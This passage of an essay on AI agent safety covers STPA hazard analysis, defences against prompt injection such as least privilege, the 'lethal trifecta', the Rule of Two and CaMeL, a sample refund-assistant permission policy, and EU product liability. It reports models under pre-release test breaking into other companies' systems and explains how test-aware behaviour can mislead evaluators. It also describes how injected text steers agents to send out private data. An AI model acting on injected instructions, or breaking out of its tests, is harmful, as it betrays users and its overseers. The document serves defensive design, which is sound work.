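Lee and colleagues propose software that would update a safety case after every design change or round of tests. Kasneci and Kasneci also want assurance to continue throughout a product's use, and cite 2023 and 2024 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both approaches depend on the shop learning that something has changed, so the provider of a hosted model has to announce its updates.

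### Does a scope this wide have an end?

Critics can fairly say that a safety team responsible for everything has no specific duties. Dobbe's analysis covers public institutions and workplace culture, and Kasneci and Kasneci's fifth layer extends to all information online. An auditor could not certify that a single business, such as a kitchenware shop, has kept that information trustworthy.

For STPA, Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. This puts the refund tool, the logs and the employee's workload inside the shop's system and leaves the state of the internet outside it. They also suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Each requirement refers back to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so an auditor can pick any requirement and ask for the test that supports it. A requirement such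 as "Refunds on an order must never total more than the customer paid" is easier to audit than "the model has good judgment".

An auditor cannot check the list's completeness in the same way. Leveson and Thomas maintain that their four types of unsafe command cover every possibility, but this holds only for the commands in the diagram. If the analyst forgets the store-credit tool, the company can still lose money through it even when every entry is correct. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal way to write out causes so that reviewers can find gaps, but this helps more with the causes of a listed command than with a missing command. Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA found more problems than older methods in every comparison, and at lower cost. They have a stake in the method, so the claim deserves some caution.

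The cost of this analysis is a difficulty for a small business. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes methods like STPA as labour-intensive and examines AI tools that do part of the work. These tools introduce new hazards, such as model calls missing from the log or reports that mix results from different model versions. A software firm that sells the same assistant to 500 shops could spread the cost across them by doing one analysis and leaving each shop to add its own policies and limits.

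The objection is harder to answer for a general-purpose chatbot. Khlaaf argues that without a defined range of operating conditions, a model has so many possible uses that its risks are intractable to evaluate. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task for much the same reason. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar problem with an electric motor for cars, which was harder to analyse for every possible arrangement of wheels and axles than for one actual design. A developer selling an AI model for any purpose has the same problem as the motor's maker. It can test for abilities that are dangerous almost everywhere, but it cannot complete a hazard analysis for shops, hospitals and schools it has never seen.

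### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) makes the opposite complaint, that product safety covers too little. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, so car makers can build first and test before sale. Korzekwa argues that advanced AI may cause serious harm while its developer is still building and testing it. He allows that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside other rules.

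When he wrote this, his evidence was mostly small experiments and arguments about future systems, but there are now real cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, but did not affect OpenAI's own products or customer data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during pre-release testing.

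Any definition of safety work that starts when a product reaches its customers leaves out these events. The systems view covers them better because Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before a design exists. An AI developer's test environment is also a system, with staff and monitoring software as the controllers and a break-in at another company as one of the losses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The shop has no part in that work because it receives the model only after training and testing.

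Korzekwa's other argument is a bigger problem for both views. He doubts that tests of a finished AI reliably predict what it will do in use, and cites Charles Ofria's simulation of evolving organisms. Ofria measured how fast each mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing there, but kept reproducing as before outside it. In an STPA diagram, test results like these would appear as misleading feedback to the people in charge. The analyst can mark that feedback as a cause of accidents and require limits that hold whatever the tests show, but the diagram does not provide a reliable way to measure what the AI will do in use.

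## The case for limiting what the model can reach and do

Security engineers assume that the model will sometimes be wrong or misled, however well it did in tests, so they have ordinary software check each action before it takes effect. If the shop's model tries to refund order 4471 while answering Ruth, the refund tool finds that the order belongs to Martin and rejects the request. The check works whether the model misread a digit or followed an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, likewise recommends controls that stay effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

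### Why training does not remove prompt injection

Websites once had a similar weakness. If a program pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could type a command of her own, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection.

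Language models have no such separation. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A developer can mark where Ruth's email begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too, and only training makes the model pay attention to them.

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside emails and documents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such defences rely on learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee. The model also has to act on much of what it reads. "Pay the enclosed invoice" is a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to settle her bills, but an attack if she asked only for a summary.

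*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on tasks that left more or less to outside text. A standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request.

Attackers can also try again. A filter that catches 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Real attackers do better because they learn from their results. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect prompt injection, blocked every standard attack in Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o-mini. When the attacking software could revise its wording after seeing which attempts worked, 28.0% of attacks succeeded.

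The best evidence against the need for such limits comes from newer models. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a test Anthropic commissioned of auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode reviews actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in July 2026. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is greater. Willison says he would love to believe the problem is solved, but wants more independent confirmation.

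The shop could probably tolerate a 0.4% failure rate if the worst result were a wrong £38 refund, but not if it were a stranger getting a copy of every customer's address. The model's permissions determine which of these is the worst result.

### Limits that ordinary software can enforce

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its present task needs. The easiest way to connect an assistant to a shop's records is often a login that opens the whole database, but the assistant needs only Ruth's orders to answer her. Its access to tools should be limited in the same way. OpenAI points out that searching support tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company carry different risks, so approving a connection to a service should not approve everything the service can do.

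An assistant that serves many people should have the same permissions as the person it is currently serving, and no more. It doesn't need that person's password for this. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording whom it acts for, so that investigators can later tell the agent's actions from the user's.

The agent uses credentials, such as keys or access tokens, to get access to other systems. OpenAI advises issuing credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one resource. It also advises keeping them out of the text that the model reads, since the model cannot reveal a key that was not in that text. In an emergency, operators have to stop the agent and cancel its credentials separately, because a token already issued to another service may keep working after the agent has stopped.

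Staff also need a test environment with invented orders and a payment account that holds no real money, so the shop's owner can see what a new instruction does before it affects customers. Willison similarly advises that any credentials coding agents can access should belong to accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits.

A spending limit caps the loss from a mistake, but an agent can stay within the limit and still make a payment that nobody authorised. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription for signing documents is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be allowed, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI therefore recommends separate approval for new commitments.

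Coding agents often work in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses they can reach. OpenAI describes an agent that, while fixing a bug, finds text in the code telling it to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Although the attack may waste the agent's time, rules on the code repository block both changes, network limits restrict where data can go, and the agent can propose a fix but not deploy it to the live product.

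Making actions reversible gives people time to catch what the other limits miss. If the shop waits a day before paying each refund, someone can cancel a wrong one. But once a stranger has read Martin's address, no one can undo the disclosure. OpenAI therefore tells security teams to look for the most serious effect an agent can complete before an independent person or system has to approve the next step.

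### Combinations that let an attacker steal data

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent's design combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Even loading an image from an outside website can send data out, because the image's address can contain it. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, and vendors have usually fixed reported cases by blocking the agent's ability to send data out.

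Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own. It needs at least human approval or another reliable check. Property C is wider than the third part of Willison's trifecta. An agent that read strangers' emails and could delete orders but send nothing out would not meet the trifecta, but it would have all three of Meta's properties.

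Meta's examples restrict one property without always removing it:

| Agent | Properties kept | Restriction on the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions, and the agent sees little private information |
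| Internal coding agent | B and C | The product filters out data by where it came from and who wrote it |

The Rule of Two addresses the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. An agent could satisfy the rule and still send Ruth's £38 to Martin. Memory also complicates the rule, because a note saved from an attacker's email can bring untrusted text into a later session that looks clean.

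### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Cutting off a whole property is crude, because an assistant that handles someone's correspondence must both read and send emails. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, allows both but tracks the origin of each piece of data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

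1. A "privileged" model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it.
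5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address fails, it can block the message or ask the user.

Text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but DeepMind's researchers found a gap in it. An attacker's text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and a correct program would then send the message there. The tags and policies close this gap.

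Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, which extends CaMeL, state a rule of this kind for payments:

send money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted).

"Tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. Their system checks such rules against the whole program before any tool runs. It can also require that something eventually happens, such as every open security ticket being resolved or passed on. CaMeL's own checks can only allow or deny each call as it comes, so they would stop the shop from paying a wrong refund but would not ensure that it pays one it owes.

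Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools for work such as banking, team messaging and travel booking. It records how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out an attacker's. Ma and colleagues used three of its task sets. With no attack under way, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of tasks without CaMeL and 26.3% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

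Those two models are small by current standards, and CaMeL gives the privileged model the hard task of planning in code without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version on five models and found that the loss tends to shrink as models improve and is modest for the strongest. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, since one task can require writing a program, repairing it and calling the quarantined model several times.

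CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without them on the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The same paper reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without this loss, so the trade-off may be partly due to CaMeL's design.

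All these systems have difficulty with requests that let a document determine what the agent does. If a user tells an agent to pay whatever a document says, the recipient is supposed to come from the document, so a tag recording that origin is the same for a real bill and a forged one. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds this problem in four independently designed systems and treats it as a general limit of tracking data flows.

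CaMeL also assumes that the person giving the instructions can be trusted. The kitchenware shop can't assume this, because anyone can write in with instructions. It needs to tie the assistant's permissions to a customer whose identity the shop has checked.

### A permission policy for the refund assistant

The shop's assistant reads strangers' emails, opens order records, sends replies and pays refunds, so it has all three of Meta's properties. The hypothetical policy below lets it keep reading emails but restricts its access to order records and its ability to send replies and pay refunds.

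When Ruth writes in, the product answers with a fixed message asking her to sign in with her password and a code sent to her phone. A thief who controls only her email account cannot do this. After she signs in, ordinary software opens a case under her customer number, issues a credential that expires in 30 minutes and starts the model afresh, with no text from other customers' cases. The model cannot change the customer number or see the credential. It can make only these requests:

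| Request | What the model fills in | What ordinary software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Order number | The order belongs to the signed-in customer. The result leaves out card details. |
| Read the returns policy | Nothing | Software supplies the version now in force. |
| Request a refund | Order number and item | The customer owns the order. The warehouse has scanned the returned item, or an employee has accepted the claim. Software sets the amount, pays only the original card and holds the payment for 24 hours. |
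| Reply | Plain text | The text appears only on the customer's account page, without links or images. Her email says only that a message is waiting. |
| Save or recall a note | The note | The note stays in this customer's record, and no check treats it as permission. |
| Pass the case to an employee | A summary | The employee sees the order and the customer's own words and photographs beside the summary. |
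| Anything else | Not applicable | Software refuses it. |

Only an employee can deny a refund, and any case still open after two days automatically goes to an employee. Test copies of the product use invented orders and a payment account with no real money.

For a signed-in customer *c*, the payment software pays for item *i* on order *o* only if all of these hold:

- owner(*o*) = *c*
- the scan or the employee's decision is on record for *i*
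- the shop has not already refunded *i*
- repaid(*o*) + price(*i*) ≤ paid(*o*), where "repaid" includes money that the customer's bank has returned
- refunds so far today + price(*i*) ≤ £500

The model controls only *o* and *i*. Everything else comes from the sign-in, the shop's records, the warehouse or an employee.

Suppose an attacker emails the shop with text telling the assistant to refund Ruth's order to his card and send him the last ten orders. If he doesn't sign in, there is no case and the model can't access any order. If he signs in to his own account, his text might make the model write whatever he wants, but the software will still refuse to open or refund anyone else's order. He can see his own orders and get back only what the warehouse or an employee has already approved, on the card he paid with. The refund request has no field for another card, and the reply has no field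 for another recipient. The model receives no information about Ruth in his case, so its reply can't reveal any.

The attacker's text might reach Ruth's own case, perhaps because she pastes in a strange message. The model can then see her order, but its reply goes only to her account page, and a page without outside images or links cannot pass her details to the attacker's server. The same checks also catch innocent mistakes, such as swapped digits in an order number.

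All this depends on the sign-in, the ownership records and the checking software working correctly. An employee could also approve a false claim, with or without the model's help. The policy doesn't control what Ruth does after reading a reply. The assistant could invent a 90-day returns period or tell her to ring an attacker's phone number. Filters and a better model still help against those failures.

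### Excessive permissions in OWASP's lists

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released one for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce its ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, starting with attackers redirecting an agent's goal. The next two entries both involve excessive permissions. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts, too much privilege or poisoned inputs, while identity and privilege abuse covers agents that reuse, extend or leak access they have inherited. For example, a refund tool that could pay any card would be open to misuse, and an assistant running on the shop owner's own login would risk identity and privilege abuse.

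OWASP's separate, broader list of risks for language model applications ranks "excessive agency" third in its 2026 edition. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and incident records agree most clearly on this risk, and that the job is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Zenity sells agent security and backs the project, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the incident records need to be examined separately.

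### Lost functions, setup work and growing permissions

The shop's policy makes the assistant less useful. Ruth can't get her £38 straight away, because she has to send the kettle back or wait for an employee to look at her photograph. Someone who received a kettle as a present can't ask about it, since the order belongs to the giver. A customer without a phone to hand needs another way to sign in.

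Larger products give up functions too. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests so that an injected instruction has fewer ways to send data out. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong in this mode. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode isn't meant for everyone, but that losing functions is worthwhile for people at higher risk. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept the same trade-off, with designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

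Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. DeepMind's researchers list this among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that people asked to approve too many actions will approve everything. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such rules through. A shop owner would probably need the software firm to supply rules that are safe from the start.

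Permission rules can also have flaws. Anthropic allowed Claude's web page tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which should have stopped Claude from sending data out in an address it made up. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile website could use those links to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed this exception. A permission rule's failures are easier to trace than a model's, and a correction holds every time, but someone has to find the flaw first.

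Permissions tend to grow after launch. OpenAI warns that an update may allow a read-only connection to change data, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. People also widen access because strict limits get in the way of work or push staff towards unsupervised tools. OpenAI prefers temporary access to permanent access. If the shop's owner raises the daily limit on total refunds before Christmas, the software can automatically return it to £500 on 2 January.

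### Wide freedom for low-risk tasks

Few security engineers want this much control over everything an agent does. Kasneci and Kasneci propose three levels of control. Software may carry out low-risk actions automatically, a person who can see the evidence confirms medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones need an independent check. A shop can give an assistant as much creative freedom as it likes if the assistant drafts product descriptions in a sandbox and can't access customer data or publish. OpenAI similarly suggests starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as evidence grows that the limits work.

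Even some refunds are low-risk. The shop might pay claims under £15 without requiring a scan or involving an employee, up to £60 a day. If attackers fooled the model every day for 30 days and nobody noticed, the shop would lose at most £1,800. The owner can compare that with the cost of staff time and the goodwill of customers who get their money at once. She can't set a similar allowance for other people's addresses, because the harm would fall on Martin rather than her, and she couldn't reverse it.

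The risk of an action also depends on what else the agent can do. OpenAI notes that an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages could disclose that data, and tells companies to test such combinations. Products made of several agents have the same problem on a larger scale. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which CaMeL protected each agent separately, but an injected instruction still got through because one agent included untrusted data in the instructions it passed to another. Their remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The shop therefore doesn't have to restrict its description writer further if the refund assistant treats everything the writer sends as untrusted data.

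## The case for holding the company that built the product responsible

A shop owner who can't write a permission policy for her refund assistant depends on the software firm that sells it. Product liability law gives the firm a financial reason to build in such safeguards, because it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products.

The firm decided that its refund tool would accept any order number, and neither Ruth nor Martin had a say in that. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* that people cannot check whether a product is safe before they buy it. The firm also learns more from failures than a single shop does. A shop that sends two refunds to the wrong card in a year will probably put it down to bad luck. If 500 shops report their errors to the firm, it can see that the model swaps digits and correct the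 tool for all of them.

In law and economics, the "cheapest cost avoider" is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will prevent it whenever prevention costs less. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that legal scholars expect liability to push AI developers towards safer designs for this reason. A provider can also spread the cost of the remaining accidents over all its customers, while a victim has to bear a loss alone.

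### What makes a product defective

Strict liability spares the victim from having to show that the company was careless, as she would in a negligence case. She still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so a manufacturer doesn't pay every time someone gets hurt. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out the three kinds of defect that American law recognises, which could all occur in the refund assistant:

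- **Manufacturing defect:** one copy departs from the maker's own design. The firm includes an ownership check in its product but leaves it out when setting up one shop's copy.
- **Design defect:** the design itself carries more risk than benefit. The firm never builds an ownership check for anyone.
- **Failure to warn:** the instructions or warnings are inadequate. The firm knows that the assistant confuses old and current returns policies, but doesn't tell shops to delete the old ones.

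To prove a design defect, an American claimant usually has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer, affordable and practical. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A claimant could easily propose the missing ownership check as an alternative, because it only has to compare two customer numbers. Someone who blamed the model for misreading a digit would have to show that the AI developer could have trained a more accurate model at reasonable cost. The alternative-design test therefore tends to favour claims about the software around the model.

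*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that strict product liability in American law has drifted towards negligence for design and warning defects, since the claimant in effect has to show that the maker could reasonably have done better. Liability for manufacturing defects has stayed strict, and the paper considers a similarly strict rule workable for AI harms in which nobody can identify a fault.

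### Is a confirmation step worth its cost?

The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for deciding when a missing precaution is careless. A company is at fault if the burden of the precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies it to AI products, with *B* as the cost of safeguards such as content filters or human oversight. Since most safeguards remove only part of a risk, the useful comparison is

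*B* < *N* × *p* × *e* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of refunds a year, *p* the share that go wrong, *e* the share of those errors that the safeguard prevents and *L* the average loss from one error.

Suppose the software firm is considering a confirmation step. Before the assistant pays, the customer types the order number again, and software blocks the refund if it differs from the number the model chose. All the figures here are invented:

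- Refunds: 500 shops × 200 a month × 12 = 1,200,000 a year.
- Wrong refunds without the step: 1 in 1,000, or 1,200 a year.
- Average loss, including staff time: £60.
- Errors prevented: three in four, or 900 a year.
- Loss prevented: 900 × £60 = £54,000 a year.
- Cost: £6,000 for engineering and £24,000 for extra messages and calls from confused customers, or £30,000 a year.

The step saves more than it costs, so a claimant could propose it as a reasonable alternative design. It would be worthwhile unless the error rate fell below about 1 in 1,800.

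A shop acting alone, by contrast, would save only £108 a year from the step and would have to spend £6,000 to build it. Each of the 500 shops would sensibly do nothing, although together they lose £54,000 a year that spending £30,000 would prevent. If the firm adds the step and also pays for the 300 errors that still get through, those errors cost it £18,000, which it could recover by charging each shop £3 more a month.

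The comparison also depends on which safeguards the product already has. If an ownership check already stopped 95% of the errors, 60 would remain, and the confirmation step would prevent 45 of them. The step would save £2,700 a year at a cost of £30,000. A firm should therefore compare several designs rather than adopt the first safeguard that pays for itself.

Rare, severe harm is harder to include because the firm would have almost no data for estimating its probability. If one in 10,000 wrong orders gave an address to someone who then caused a £1 million injury, the expected loss would be £120,000 a year, more than the loss from all the misdirected refunds combined.

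### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (EU Directive 2024/2853, 2024) replaces rules from 1985. It originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, but the software firm would have to take it into account when selling to shops in Ireland or Germany.

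Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (governing coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

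Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or on the provider's servers. Information is not a product, so the rules don't cover a mistake in an e-book. The directive doesn't make clear which category a chatbot's answer belongs to. If a chatbot tells Ruth that her cracked kettle is safe and the kettle scalds her, the company could argue that the answer was information, while Ruth could argue that the company's software malfunctioned.

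Anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it or sells it under their own name counts as its manufacturer. The software firm is therefore the assistant's manufacturer. The AI developer manufactures a component and shares liability if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. Ruth could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she could also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A shop that puts its own name on the assistant could also count as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about companies that sell agents under their own brand.

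A business can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control and putting it into service. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard. Connecting an AI assistant to a tool that gives medical advice might qualify, but rewording its greeting wouldn't. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's official guidance on product rules contains a similar test, which officials designed for separate software updates. That test is harder to apply to an agent whose behaviour changes gradually.

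The American definition of a defect is based on the product's condition at the time of sale, but under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer stays responsible for software for as long as it can supply updates. If an AI developer changes its hosted model overnight and the new version causes an injury, the developer cannot escape liability by proving that the old version was safe. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. According to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

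**Cybersecurity.** Under the directive, a product can be defective because it is too easy to attack, and the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. Without this rule, a provider could blame the harm from a prompt injection on whoever wrote the malicious email. The directive doesn't oblige companies to supply updates, but a company is liable for harm caused by its failure to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. The company may owe less if the injured person carelessly failed to install an available update.

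**Evidence.** Ruth would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although the relevant records belong to the companies. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and explain it in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

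- The company fails to disclose the evidence it has to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Courts can presume on similar grounds that the defect caused the damage. Ruth would not have to explain how the model works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

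### Which losses the directive covers

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company that runs a shop cannot. A claim depends as much on the kind of damage as on the defect.

| What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A defective product injures someone | Yes |
| A victim develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A faulty controller starts a fire in someone's home | Yes, but not for the defective product itself |
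| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a shop's order records | No, because the data served a professional purpose |
| £38 goes to the wrong card | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Ruth learns Martin's address | Not by itself, though data protection law may give him a claim |

The new rules remove an old €500 threshold for property damage, so people can claim for smaller losses. But the £54,000 of refund losses in the worked comparison is entirely financial, so the directive gives the software firm no reason to spend £30,000 preventing it. Any pressure to do so has to come from contracts, consumer law or customers who threaten to leave. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses.

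The cheapest-avoider argument for provider liability applies to misdirected money as well as to injuries, but the European directive mainly protects people's bodies, minds and belongings. It therefore does little about the everyday errors that a refund assistant is most likely to make.

### What engineers need to be able to show

A software firm that is sued will have to explain decisions its engineers made years earlier. An injured person generally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period. Reed Smith advises companies to find out now where they keep their design, testing, security and update records and how quickly they could collect and explain them.

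For the refund assistant, a useful file might contain:

| Record | Contents | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Design decisions | The alternatives considered, their costs and test results, and the reason for the choice | Whether a safer design was practical |
| Known failures | Wrong refunds per 1,000 for each model version, and reports from shops | What the firm could have discovered, and when |
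| Warnings | What the firm told shops about old returns policies, with dates | Whether shops had the instructions they needed |
| Update history | Which version ran when, what changed and who approved it | When a defect arose, and who controlled the product |
| Security support | Reported weaknesses, dates of fixes and the end of support | Whether the firm supplied necessary updates |

Before release, the team should write down how it compared the designs. A reason such as "We rejected the confirmation step because the ownership check already stops 95% of errors" is good if test results support it. The directive doesn't require a European claimant to show an alternative design, and a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. The record still helps the firm explain why people could not reasonably expect more safety, and an American court might ask for the comparison directly.

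A warning can't replace a safer design. According to the EU directive's preamble, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect of a product. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lapse in concentration. A warning like "Please check your order number carefully" would therefore do little to protect a firm from liability if its product could have checked the number itself.

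Honest records can hurt the company that keeps them. A note that the team left out the ownership check to save £10,000 would help the claimant, so managers may prefer that nobody write it. The presumption against companies that withhold evidence discourages them from hiding such a note, but is less effective at getting them to write one. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for agent liability, would treat inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect. Under that rule, a company would risk more by keeping poor records than by recording a decision it later regretted.

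### Uses that nobody foresaw

The open-ended uses of a general-purpose model complicate liability as well as hazard analysis. Product liability generally excludes misuse and later changes that the manufacturer could not reasonably foresee, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that, on one reading of the proposed version of the directive, a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning is beyond its maker's control. On that reading, the maker of a therapy chatbot might not be at fault if the chatbot urged a patient to self-harm.

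The preamble to the final directive supports the opposite view, since it holds manufacturers responsible for unexpected behaviour that their designs make possible. A developer can also foresee a failure without foreseeing the use in which it occurs. An AI developer may never have imagined its model in a kitchenware shop, but it knows that models misread numbers and follow instructions hidden in emails. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly argues that the fabrication of legal citations is a foreseeable engineering risk if it follows from a model's architecture and its input.

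The software firm chose to use the model in a refund assistant, so it can foresee wrong refunds. The directive reflects this by letting a component maker escape liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. An AI developer could use this defence if the software firm had given a reasonably good model a refund tool with no ownership check.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody, not just the manufacturer itself, could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Prompt injection and invented answers are too well known for this defence to help much, although it might cover a new kind of failure. Member states may restrict the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

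The objection is stronger when people use a general chatbot directly. If someone asks a chatbot to calculate a drug dose, no software firm has chosen that use or tested the product for it. A court would have to decide how much safety the public can expect from a product that people use for almost anything, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects "defect" to be hard to interpret for complex, adaptive systems. *Acting with AI* says product liability fits cleanly only when AI works like a bounded tool. For agents with more freedom to plan, it proposes examining how the person and the agent interacted, but it accepts that strict liability serves victims better when there is no record of the interaction.

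### Would liability keep useful products off the market?

A company that pays for all the harm its product causes may receive only a small share of the benefit. A free tutoring app might help a million pupils and earn its maker very little, and one large claim could lead the maker to withdraw it. A cautious company could also make its product refuse so often that it becomes useless.

European politicians are having a version of this argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a debate in October about a separate AI liability law, after the European Commission withdrew an earlier proposal in 2025. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak replied, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

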